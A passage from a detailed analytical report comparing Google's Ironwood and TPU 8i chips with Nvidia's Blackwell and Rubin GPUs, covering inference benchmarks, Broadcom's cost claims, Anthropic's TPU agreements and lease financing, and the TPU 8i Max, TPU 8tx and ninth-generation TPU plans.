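| Median response time of 20 seconds | 9.8 cents | 10.6 cents | 13.2 cents |

Ironwood's advantage came mostly from its lower cost. At 20 tokens per second, it processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, about 5% more than either GPU. At most other speeds it was slower than the GPUs, but cheap enough to make up for it. The B200 was the better buy in a small part of the range, around a median response time of 30 seconds.

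Ironwood's cost advantage over the B200 was largest at 256 simultaneous requests, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar. But at that load, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

Ironwood did less well against the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300-class GPUs. At medium response times, the Nvidia rack delivered about 30% more per dollar, even though the comparison used Google's own low cost for Ironwood. At short and long response times, the two were roughly competitive. The Nvidia rack had a software advantage because it used disaggregated serving, in which separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode. Google has used this method internally for years, but its version for outside customers wasn't ready.

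Google also had yet to optimise speculative decoding in its software for outside customers. In this technique, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The tests used random prompts, so they don't show how Ironwood handles AI agents, which reuse long instructions and conversation histories. These gaps suggest that Ironwood's results will improve, though Nvidia's software will probably improve too.

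The tests are only partly independent. Google engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this one model, and the main component, TorchTPU, was still in private testing, so other researchers couldn't yet repeat the results. The costs are estimates from a cost model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. A customer who runs a less carefully tuned model or pays a different price could get a different ranking.

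#### What the results imply for TPU 8i

Ironwood could compete with Blackwell because the two have similar memory bandwidth and 8-bit speed. TPU 8i has less than half of Rubin's bandwidth, so the September results can't be assumed to hold for the next generation. The Qwen3.5 configurations that the study describes also split the model over only four Ironwood chips, so they provide little evidence about communication across a large pod, where TPU 8i differs most from Ironwood.

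TPU 8i removes one of Ironwood's handicaps, the lack of 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs keep their lead over Ironwood when they use 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality. Ibarra and colleagues expect TPU 8i to be competitive with the Vera Rubin rack, mainly because it supports 4-bit arithmetic. They planned to test TPU 8i against Nvidia's chips with both using 4-bit numbers, which would be the first good check on Tan's claim.

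### Whether custom chips cost less than half as much

Tan also said that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU. He was answering Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who had worked out Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt. Rasgon added up the customers' plans and got about 10 gigawatts for fiscal 2027 and 20 for fiscal 2028. Broadcom forecasts AI revenue of $115 billion and $230 billion for those years:

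$115 billion / 10 = $11.5 billion per gigawatt

$230 billion / 20 = $11.5 billion per gigawatt

Rasgon said a competitor had suggested about $40 billion. He didn't name the competitor, but Kress had given that figure for Vera Rubin a week earlier. Tan told him, "you made my point exactly."

Broadcom's figure is 29% of Nvidia's, so at first sight it more than supports Tan. But the two numbers measure different things.

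#### Gigawatts and equipment

Tan had just warned Rasgon that the full 30 gigawatts might not go into service within the two years, and Broadcom's revenue forecast is based on "somewhat less". If customers deploy 25 gigawatts, the same revenue comes to $13.8 billion per gigawatt. Revenue per gigawatt would reach half of Nvidia's figure only if deployment fell to about 17 gigawatts, so this correction alone doesn't overturn the claim.

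Kress's $40 billion figure covers Rubin GPUs, Vera processors, networking within and between racks, and Groq chips. She called it a "revenue opportunity", so it appears to be what Nvidia would earn if a customer bought the full range. Huang expects most data centres to do without Groq chips, so they would pay Nvidia less.

Broadcom's AI revenue comes from XPUs and networking chips. A TPU data centre also needs host processors, server memory, racks and optical switches. Much of the money for these goes to other companies, so Rasgon's figure leaves it out. The figure does include some networking chips unrelated to XPUs, because Broadcom also sells switches to companies that use other AI chips.

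#### Margins

Nvidia also reported a higher gross margin, 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October, compared with about 67% for Broadcom's semiconductor business in its third quarter. At a margin of 75%, equipment that sells for $40 billion costs Nvidia $10 billion, and at 67% Nvidia would charge about $30 billion for it. The difference in margins accounts for roughly $10 billion of the $28.5 billion gap, and the rest must come from the equipment included, the number of gigawatts or cheaper hardware.

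TPU customers sometimes pay another margin on top of Broadcom's. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood costs Google $1.03 per hour to own and run. Their results imply hourly costs of about $1.21 for an outside buyer of an Ironwood, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. Google's cost is thus 60% of the B200's and 46% of the B300's, while an outside buyer's is 70% and 54%, so "less than half" is true only of Google's own cost compared with the B300's.

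#### What a gigawatt costs the customer

According to Thuener, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone closed a $35 billion deal in June to finance one gigawatt of Ironwood capacity for Anthropic. Huang said a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia equipment costs about $60 billion, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia.

If the $35 billion covers the whole data centre, the TPU version costs 58% as much as Nvidia's. If it covers only the computing equipment, the TPU version costs 88% as much. Thuener didn't specify what the money covers, and it may include reserves or financing costs, so the true ratio could be lower. Both figures are above half and well above the 29% in Rasgon's calculation.

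The comparison could shift in 2027. Kress said Nvidia had raised its prices, effective from the first quarter of its next financial year, which begins around the end of January, because memory had become expensive. Higher memory prices will also affect TPU 8i, which carries as much HBM as Rubin.

Even a correct cost per gigawatt doesn't give the cost of an answer, which also depends on the chips' performance. If a TPU 8i costs half as much as a Rubin, it provides about 10% less memory bandwidth per dollar and 42% less dense 4-bit arithmetic. It provides more bandwidth per dollar only if it costs less than 45% as much as a Rubin, and more arithmetic per dollar only if it costs less than 29% as much. If Tan's claims of equal performance and less than half the cost are both correct, customers would get more than twice as much output per dollar. The Ironwood tests found an advantage of that size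 only against the B300, at Google's internal cost and with long waits for answers.

### Nvidia's reply

Huang had answered similar claims a week before Tan spoke. On the August call, an analyst asked him about AI companies that take Nvidia's investment while designing their own chips, and mentioned Jalapeño. Huang replied that many XPUs are "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service", while customers can use Nvidia's equipment in any cloud and for every stage of a model's life, from preparing data to running agents. He didn't dispute any specific claim about speed or cost.

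His argument is about how long the equipment stays useful. A customer who spends $60 billion on a data centre wants to be able to use it for other work if the original plan changes. If a GPU can earn money for twice as long as a cheaper custom chip, the custom chip has to cost half as much just to match its cost per year. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but lenders and cloud companies that can't predict their customers' needs have reason to take it seriously.

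It applies less well to TPUs than to a chip such as Jalapeño. Google uses TPUs to train models as well as run them, rents TPUs to outside customers and now sells some. The InferenceX tests show that TPUs can also run another company's open-weight model efficiently, but doing so took special tuning. Nvidia's GPUs usually support a popular new model on the day it comes out, which can matter more than a lower price per token to a company that often changes models.

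Google offers Vera Rubin machines to its cloud customers alongside TPUs, and Kress said in August that every major hyperscaler had already ordered the system. Many of Google's customers have software written for Nvidia's chips and would otherwise rent them from a competitor, so the offering doesn't mean that Google considers TPU 8i inferior. Once TPU 8i becomes generally available, customers can test Broadcom's claim for their own work by running the same model on both systems in Google's cloud and comparing the bills.

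## Who receives Ironwood and TPU 8i

Google received the first TPU 8i chips. Anthropic, the other large TPU buyer, is receiving Ironwoods in 2026, and Broadcom expects to supply it with TPU 8i in 2027.

Broadcom ships both generations at once largely because customers choose chips long before they use them. Anthropic secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic announced a very large TPU order in October 2025, six months before Google unveiled TPU 8i, so Ironwood was the newest TPU it could plan around.

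Switching to TPU 8i partway through would also be difficult, because it uses different host processors and a different network and so needs its own racks. Ironwood is also the more general chip, which suits Anthropic because the company both trains and runs Claude on TPUs and other hardware.

### Google and its cloud customers

Tan didn't say what Google does with its TPU 8i chips. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) lists four uses for TPUs in general: training and serving Gemini, running AI agents, serving Google's cloud customers and, most recently, equipping customers' own data centres. Google doesn't appear to have named a product that runs on TPU 8i. Serving Gemini is the most likely first use, because Google controls the model and the machines and can fix early problems without involving a customer.

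Cloud customers probably can't rent the chip yet. In mid-November Google Cloud still listed every eighth-generation chip as "Coming soon", and Google seems not to have announced a release by 5 December. That left it less than four weeks to keep its April promise of general availability in 2026. Google may want the early chips for itself, so a delay wouldn't necessarily mean that Broadcom had delivered few. Cloud companies also often give selected customers access before a general release.

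Ironwood is available to anyone. Vahdat says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Google Cloud says the trading firm Citadel Securities runs research workloads two to four times faster and at 30% lower cost on Ironwood, but doesn't specify what hardware the firm used before.

### Anthropic's agreements

The October 2025 order was for up to a million TPUs through Google Cloud. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Anthropic values the order at "tens of billions of dollars" and expects it to bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity into use in 2026. These figures imply a little over a kilowatt per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment.

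In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second agreement, with both Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity starting in 2027. Anthropic gave no exact figure, but Broadcom stated in a filing, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of the larger total through Broadcom. By September, Tan put the figure at five gigawatts.

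| Date | Who gave the figure | Capacity | How Anthropic gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Up to a million TPUs, well over 1 GW, in 2026 | Google Cloud |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | "Multiple gigawatts" from 2027 | Agreement with Google and Broadcom |
| April 2026 | Broadcom | About 3.5 GW from 2027 | Through Broadcom |
| June 2026 | Broadcom | More than 1 GW from mid-2026 | Leased chips at Fluidstack sites |
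| September 2026 | Tan | 1 GW of Ironwood in 2026 | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Tan | 5 GW of TPU 8i in 2027 | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Tan | A further 10 GW in 2028 | Not stated |

The increase from 3.5 to five gigawatts may not be a new order. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written in June, counts the April agreement with Google and Broadcom as five gigawatts. Anthropic could be getting 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom and renting the other 1.5 from Google. Tan spoke of what Anthropic would "deploy", which covers both, and Broadcom earns money either way because it also supplies Google's chips. But he may have been describing a larger order.

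It is less clear which deal the 2026 gigawatt belongs to. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* treats it as part of the October agreement with Google Cloud. In June, however, Broadcom (2026) announced financing for a "previously-announced" expansion of more than one gigawatt at sites run by Fluidstack, a data-centre developer. Anthropic leases the chips there instead of renting them as a cloud service. Either the October total included some leased chips, or Anthropic is getting roughly two gigawatts of TPUs, half leased and half rented. One gigawatt of Ironwoods is somewhat fewer than a million chips, close to the entire October order, so adding the two announcements could count most of the chips twice.

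#### Leasing chips and renting capacity

When Anthropic rents from Google, Google buys the TPUs from Broadcom, runs them in its own data centres and charges for their use. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as Google makes the capacity available.

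Under the other arrangement, which the company calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide the building and power and run the site, and Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent under a five-year lease at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. The Google commitment is close to that amount, but it may include other services and cover a different number of years, so the similar totals don't imply similar numbers of chips.

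Anthropic wants its own sites partly because its cloud providers are also its competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and that they may learn about its plans from its orders. Broadcom doesn't sell a rival to Claude, but leasing from Broadcom still leaves Anthropic dependent on Google's chip designs.

Google has said little that helps check Broadcom's numbers. In the October 2025 announcement, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed Anthropic's choice to the price-performance its teams had seen from TPUs over several years, and mentioned Ironwood. Vahdat confirmed in November 2026 that some customers could install TPUs in their own data centres, which is consistent with direct deliveries to Anthropic, but he gave no quantities.

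#### The ten gigawatts in 2028

Tan said Broadcom had "clear line of sight" to another ten gigawatts for Anthropic in 2028. Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis asked whether that number included Google, and Tan said it was for Anthropic alone.

Anthropic's prospectus estimates $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, but Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic leaves this amount out of its table of commitments. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the size of the June financing, that amount would pay for about four gigawatts. Later capacity may be cheaper, and other agreements may cover some of it, but ten gigawatts in a single year looks more like Broadcom's expectation than a firm order.

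### How investors paid for the first gigawatt

Anthropic needs far more equipment than it can pay for in advance. Broadcom set up the AI XPV Platform with Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips and networking for AI laboratories through 2028. The platform's first deal was $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt.

Under this arrangement, an investment vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the investors. Before the deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described the reported structure as two senior classes of notes, of about $6 billion and $25 billion, and a junior class of $4.5 billion. Holders of the senior notes get their money back first.

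In its quarterly report, Broadcom also describes a "backstop agreement" with an investor partner, dated 8 June, that covers a customer's lease obligations over five years. Broadcom doesn't name the customer, but the date and details match the Anthropic deal. Broadcom's exposure, which is capped at $29 billion, rises as the racks go into use and falls as the customer pays its rent. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold to reduce its loss.

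If, for example, Anthropic stopped paying rent when $20 billion was still outstanding and the racks sold for $8 billion, Broadcom would lose about $12 billion. Broadcom couldn't count on a high resale price, because Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI had collapsed, which would also make used TPUs cheap. There would also be few buyers, since few companies have the software and staff to run TPUs.

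#### Residual value or rent

On the September call, Thuener said that Broadcom might provide "modest residual value guarantees", which she considered low risk. Augment also describes Broadcom's support as a residual value guarantee, which pays out if equipment is worth less than an agreed amount at the end of a lease. The backstop described in Broadcom's quarterly report covers the rent, so it exposes Broadcom directly to the risk that Anthropic can't pay. The deal may include both guarantees, but the $29 billion refers to the rent.

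The $29 billion is also a large sum. It equals 83% of the first $35 billion and exceeds the $24 billion of cash that Broadcom held in early August. Broadcom could absorb the loss, since it generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter, but losses on a few more guarantees of that size would be harder to absorb.

Jack Adair, standing in for Melius analyst Ben Reitzes, asked whether each future gigawatt for Anthropic and OpenAI would carry a similar exposure. Thuener had nothing to announce and said Broadcom would judge each deal separately. If Broadcom guaranteed, on the same terms, the 6.3 gigawatts it expects the two companies to deploy in 2027, the maximum exposures would total about $183 billion. Actual exposure at any one time would be lower because the racks would arrive gradually and the customers would pay rent in the meantime.

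#### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

In October, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that Broadcom has also agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the $125.2 billion lease, or about a third of the rent, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can pay Broadcom its quarterly rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of money. Anthropic receives no cash under this agreement. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, rising to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would become $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares.

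Thuener had told investors in September that outside partners would provide the capital for the XPV platform, "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". This didn't contradict the notes agreement, which is separate from the platform. But Broadcom had signed that agreement with effect from 31 March, so anyone who relied on her description alone would have underestimated how much Broadcom might lend to its customer. Broadcom can reduce its own lending by naming another company to provide the money.

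KSL reports that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's rent payable immediately and also restrict its use of the notes, so Anthropic could lose the protection of the facility when it most needs it. Anthropic has already placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. The prospectus acknowledges "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom both supplies and finances the hardware.

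Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its stock-market listing. It went public in November 2026, so Broadcom's lending could now begin.

### How the orders support the $115 billion forecast

Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, which runs from 2 November 2026 to 31 October 2027. In June, it had forecast "over $100 billion", for roughly ten gigawatts, according to VectorShift. VectorShift also reports that Broadcom received more than $30 billion of new AI orders in the second fiscal quarter, nearly three times the $10.8 billion it shipped.

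Most of the customer plans below come from Tan's remarks in StatementDog's transcript. Rasgon calculated the totals by adding up the gigawatts, and Tan accepted his method.

| Customer | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 GW | A further 10 GW |
| OpenAI | 1.3 GW | More than 5 GW |
| Meta | Part of 3 GW planned through 2028 | Remainder of the 3 GW |
| Google | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs |
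| Total | About 10 GW | About 20 GW |

Anthropic accounts for half the gigawatts in 2027. If revenue were split the same way, Anthropic would bring Broadcom about $57 billion, which fits Tan's statement that Anthropic will become the largest XPU customer that year. TPU 8i would then be Broadcom's most important AI product, because both Anthropic and Google will be buying it.

The $115 billion forecast could be met even if some orders arrive late. If quarterly AI revenue stayed at the $21.7 billion forecast for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, it would total $87 billion over a full year. Growth of about 12% per quarter, far below the recent pace, would bring that to $115 billion.

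Tan's own figures suggest he allowed for long delays. Near the end of the call, he said Broadcom's products were worth $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, about twice the figure Rasgon had calculated from the forecasts. At that price, Anthropic's five gigawatts would bring in $100 billion to $150 billion, and the full $115 billion would cover only four to six gigawatts. Either Tan expects roughly half of the planned ten gigawatts to fall outside the fiscal year, or his higher figure includes equipment that Broadcom doesn't count as AI chip revenue. Some customers order complete racks instead of chips, which could explain part of the difference.

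The rack leases also make the timing of Broadcom's revenue uncertain. When an investment vehicle buys racks outright, Broadcom can normally record the sale on delivery. But if Broadcom itself leases equipment to Anthropic, accounting rules may require it to spread the revenue over the life of the lease. The terms made public so far don't show how much of the $125.2 billion Broadcom would record in fiscal 2027.

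### What could delay deliveries

Tan said Broadcom had secured the supply for both years' forecasts and that demand was even higher. He was less sure that customers would have somewhere to install the chips. Before accepting an order as realistic, Broadcom checks how much land, power and finished building space the customer has. He called these a "big concern" because construction takes a long time and determines when the chips can be used.

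He also named advanced wafers, substrates, HBM and ordinary server memory as possible bottlenecks. Broadcom's substrate plant in Singapore should begin to ease the substrate shortage in fiscal 2027, but that may not lead to more working machines if any of the other components is still in short supply.

Anthropic has tried to address the site problem by securing buildings before chips. Its first dedicated data centre opened in 2026. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and building agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases from Broadcom. Securing sites early should help Broadcom deliver on time in 2027. But Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and could put these in buildings that become available later, so the sites don't guarantee TPU orders for 2028.

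### Doubts about funding

By Rasgon's count, Anthropic and OpenAI account for about six of the ten gigawatts in 2027 and 15 of the 20 in 2028. Both companies rely on outside money. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked whether the platform would finance most of the 2028 capacity, and Thuener replied that the money would come from many sources. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 15 gigawatts would cost $525 billion, 15 times what the platform had raised by September.

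Tan defended the investment by saying that an AI laboratory could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. Anthropic's six gigawatts of TPUs would then have to bring in $180 billion a year once all of them were running. Forlini reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $46 billion. Anthropic would need to quadruple that and also earn a return on its non-TPU computing.

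Anthropic has grown faster than that before. It put its annual revenue rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion by early April 2026. Its computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. But the rent on the Broadcom lease averages $25 billion a year, more than half of the annual revenue rate in the second quarter, and Anthropic will owe most of it even if growth slows.

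Several outsiders question Broadcom's role. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, call the June backstop a risky way to increase sales. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet on a huge scale and that Broadcom had to follow. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co saw a concentrated bet that two companies would earn enough to support all the financing. Broadcom warned in its April filing that Anthropic's use of the new capacity would depend on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

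### Why Google isn't taking more

Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the September call why two younger companies would become Broadcom's largest AI customers when Google says it is short of computing capacity. He also asked how freely those companies choose their chips when they depend on cloud providers for buildings and money.

Tan answered the second part by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI use other companies' clouds for now but will run their own data centres, with chips designed for their own needs. He did not answer the question about Google, though he had said earlier that its purchases would continue to grow.

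Part of the explanation may be how Broadcom counts. If Google buys TPU 8i chips and rents them to Anthropic, Tan may include them in Anthropic's gigawatts even though Google pays for them. Google is also buying TPU 8t through MediaTek, which reduces Broadcom's share of Google's spending but not the number of TPUs Google receives. Google may also be short of powered buildings as well as chips, which would fit Kuo's explanation of the reported cut in Google's 2027 order from Broadcom.

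## TPU 8i Max, TPU 8tx and the generations planned next

On 9 November 2026, Google added two systems to the eighth generation. TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips in one package and is for models that work with very long texts. TPU 8tx is for customers whose data must stay hidden even from the people who run the data centre. Both reuse silicon that Google announced in April. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* cites ServeTheHome's view that they are new system configurations, not new chip designs.

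Google could introduce the TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx so soon because they are variants rather than chips designed from scratch. *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) reported in September that Google was shortening the interval between TPUs to six months. Google's own engineers estimate that designing a chip from scratch takes two to three years, so the six-month cycle probably includes variants like these.

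### Two TPU 8i chips in one package

According to Google Cloud, TPU 8i Max has double the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i. Google hasn't published exact figures, so the TPU 8i Max figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which doubled the TPU 8i specifications except for memory capacity.

| | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max | Rubin GPU |
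|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 20.2 petaFLOPS | 35 petaFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | 17.2 TB/s | 22 TB/s announced, 19.2 TB/s now listed |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | Probably 576 GB | 288 GB |

Dotson (2026) writes in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that Google doubled the memory. Google Cloud, however, claims only that the bandwidth doubled. The simplest way to double the bandwidth is to keep all eight HBM stacks of each chip, which would also give 576 gigabytes of memory.

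A TPU 8i Max package would have 78% of the memory bandwidth that Tom's Hardware gives for a Rubin GPU (22 terabytes per second), or 90% of the lower figure on Nvidia's current specification page. It would have 58% of Rubin's dense 4-bit speed. The package would close most of the gap in memory bandwidth without the newer HBM4, but Google would have to pay for two chips and 16 memory stacks.

#### What it gains for long texts

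Gemini can take in a million tokens at once, which Dotson equates to about 750,000 words or 1,500 pages. In the earlier 60-layer KV cache example, each token needs 122,880 bytes, so a million-token conversation needs 123 gigabytes. A TPU 8i that also holds 100 gigabytes of weights has room for one such conversation. It has to read all 223 gigabytes for every new token, which takes 26 milliseconds and limits the answer to 39 tokens per second.

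A TPU 8i Max could read the same data in 13 milliseconds and produce 77 tokens per second. Its 576 gigabytes of memory could hold three of these conversations. The larger SRAM matters less here, since its 768 megabytes would hold only 6,250 of the million tokens.

Two separate TPU 8i chips that split the model between them would have the same total memory and bandwidth as a single package. The package lets its two halves exchange results over a very short connection instead of the pod's network. How much this helps depends on the connection's speed, which Google hasn't disclosed. An operator who runs a full copy of the model on each TPU 8i would gain more from switching, because two copies leave room for only two of the long conversations.

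#### What it gains in rack space

Google Cloud says TPU 8i Max fits twice as much silicon into the existing rack footprint. This helps an operator who has run out of floor space, but two chips at full speed use about twice as much electricity and produce about twice as much heat as one. Google Cloud also claims more computing power per watt. That improvement would have to come from shorter connections, shared components or lower operating speeds, since packing chips closer together doesn't make them more efficient by itself. Tan named power and finished building space as limits on Broadcom's customers, and a denser rack mainly eases the shortage of space.

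Google hasn't named the supplier of TPU 8i Max. Broadcom supplies TPU 8i, so it is very likely to supply the double version too. If it does, anyone estimating future shipments will have to specify whether they are counting chips or packages.

### How TPU 8tx protects data in use

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine may then be able to copy it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reports that Google designed TPU 8tx partly in response to requests from highly regulated customers.

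The protection starts in the host processor, a fifth-generation AMD EPYC. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) feature encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine, a section of the server that behaves like a separate computer. The keys stay inside the processor, so the software that manages the server can read only encrypted data.

SEV then extends the protected area to the TPU. The system checks the TPU's identity and security settings, and only a TPU that passes may access the protected memory directly. According to AMD, prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in host memory and while moving between the host and the TPU.

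Inside the TPU, the multipliers need unencrypted numbers, so the chip relies on hardware isolation to keep other software away from the data during the calculation. "Encryption during use" therefore describes the host's memory and the connection to the TPU better than it describes the calculation.

A large model sends data between TPUs, and those links need protection too. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. EconoTimes adds that the cloud provider or server manufacturer has to switch on AMD's security features, so a customer should check that they are active.

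#### Speed

Google claims that confidentiality barely reduces performance, which is plausible for text generation. According to ServeTheHome, as cited by TechRadar, the TPU connects to its host through a 16-lane PCIe Gen5 link, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. The chip reads its own HBM about a hundred times faster, so a well-designed system sends little through the link once the weights are loaded, and encrypting that traffic should have little effect.

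TPU 8tx uses the TPU 8t chip, which MediaTek helped build, with TPU 8i's Boardfly network in place of the torus network. Google says this change makes latency up to two times lower than on TPU 8t, but it didn't state the test conditions.

TPU 8t, a training chip, is an odd choice for TPU 8tx, a system aimed mainly at inference. TPU 8t has 24% less memory bandwidth than TPU 8i, so if each chip holds 100 gigabytes of weights, TPU 8tx can complete at most 65 steps per second, compared with 86 on TPU 8i. TPU 8t also has only a third as much SRAM. But Google Cloud recommends TPU 8tx for small-scale training as well, so a hospital or bank could adapt a model to its private records and then run it on the same machines. Supply may have been another reason, since the choice lets Google use MediaTek's chips for inference.

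#### Why Google chose AMD

TPU 8t and TPU 8i use Google's Axion processor as their host. Google hasn't explained why TPU 8tx doesn't, but TechRadar points out that Google's existing confidential virtual machines all run on AMD or Intel processors. Google's security staff have also reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Axion would have needed similar work before Google could sell TPU 8tx with it, because the product's main attraction is trust.

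AMD's newer Venice processor would have brought little benefit. It supports a faster generation of PCIe, but the TPU 8t chip doesn't, so the connection would be no faster. ServeTheHome also links the choice to Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027. Qualification is testing before regular use, so customers probably won't get TPU 8tx before then. Tom's Hardware reported on 12 November that Google had given no price or shipping date for either new system.

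#### TPUs outside Google's buildings

Google Cloud's Mark Lohmeyer says customers need confidence that data and intellectual property "stay private, even from the underlying infrastructure" (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). The privacy risk is greater when someone other than Google runs the data centre. According to TechRadar, Lohmeyer has told reporters that selected customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centres. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs in its cloud.

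EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, first recorded revenue from selling TPU systems in the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026. An AI company that puts its model on such a system has to worry about theft of the weights, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. The identity check gives the company a technical reason to trust a machine it doesn't control, although it still has to trust AMD's and Google's hardware.

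### Reports about the ninth generation

Google has confirmed little about its ninth-generation TPU, so most of what follows comes from journalists and financial analysts with sources in the supply chain.

In June, technology press reports linked the code name Triggerfish to MediaTek and the ninth-generation TPU. *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 "Triggerfish"* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a package for AI agents that combines a general-purpose processor with the compute die. *Google prepara su TPUv9 “Triggerfish” junto a MediaTek* (MADBOXPC, 2026) adds that the chip will handle both training and inference and use HBM4E, an improved form of HBM4.

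If they are right, Triggerfish would address two weaknesses of TPU 8i. TPU 8i's memory is a generation behind Rubin's, and its TPUs can sit idle while waiting for a separate host. A combined chip would also end the use of separate chips for training and inference, which Google introduced only in April.

#### MediaTek's part and the design changes

The most specific account of a delay comes from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. According to 格隆汇's *供应链调查：谷歌TPU v9进度略有延迟* (2026), Pu's supply-chain research found that Core A, one part of the TPU v9, was about three weeks late. MediaTek would therefore have to change Core B and the input/output section, the parts it is responsible for.

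This suggests a larger role for MediaTek than on TPU 8t, where it provides only the I/O die. "Core B" sounds like a second computing part, though Pu's terms may not match Google's. A larger role would fit Tsai's remark in April that MediaTek would add more value in silicon and packaging on its next project.

Pu attributes the delay to design changes and to the yield, or share of usable parts, of substrates for EMIB, Intel's packaging method. *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (Liu, 2026) also reports design revisions but attributes the manufacturing problem to glass substrates. The two accounts may describe the same problem.

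The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, citing institutional investors, expects tape-out in January 2027 and first shipments in the first quarter of 2028, according to EconoTimes. Tape-out is when designers send the finished design to the factory. About a year from tape-out to shipment is reasonable, since it has to cover manufacturing, testing and possibly a corrected version.

A three-week delay wouldn't move a chip from mid-2027 to 2028, so either the investors expect a much longer delay than Pu does, or the chip was always due around the turn of the year. If the ninth generation doesn't ship until 2028, nearly all of the about $16 billion in AI chip revenue that MediaTek forecasts for 2027 has to come from TPU 8t chips, including those in TPU 8tx.

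#### Why Google would use Intel's packaging

A processor and its HBM need thousands of fine connections, which an ordinary circuit board can't provide. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them together on a large base layer that carries the wiring. Intel's EMIB instead uses small silicon bridges set into the substrate where two neighbouring parts meet. EMIB needs less silicon and makes very large packages easier to build. EMIB-T, a newer version, adds vertical connections through the bridges that improve power delivery to the memory.

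Google also has a simpler reason to consider Intel's EMIB packaging, which is limited capacity at TSMC. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes TSMC's CoWoS lines as sold out through 2027 and EMIB as the only credible alternative. The reported booking is for 2028, which fits the expected arrival of the ninth generation. Neither Google nor Intel appears to have confirmed the booking.

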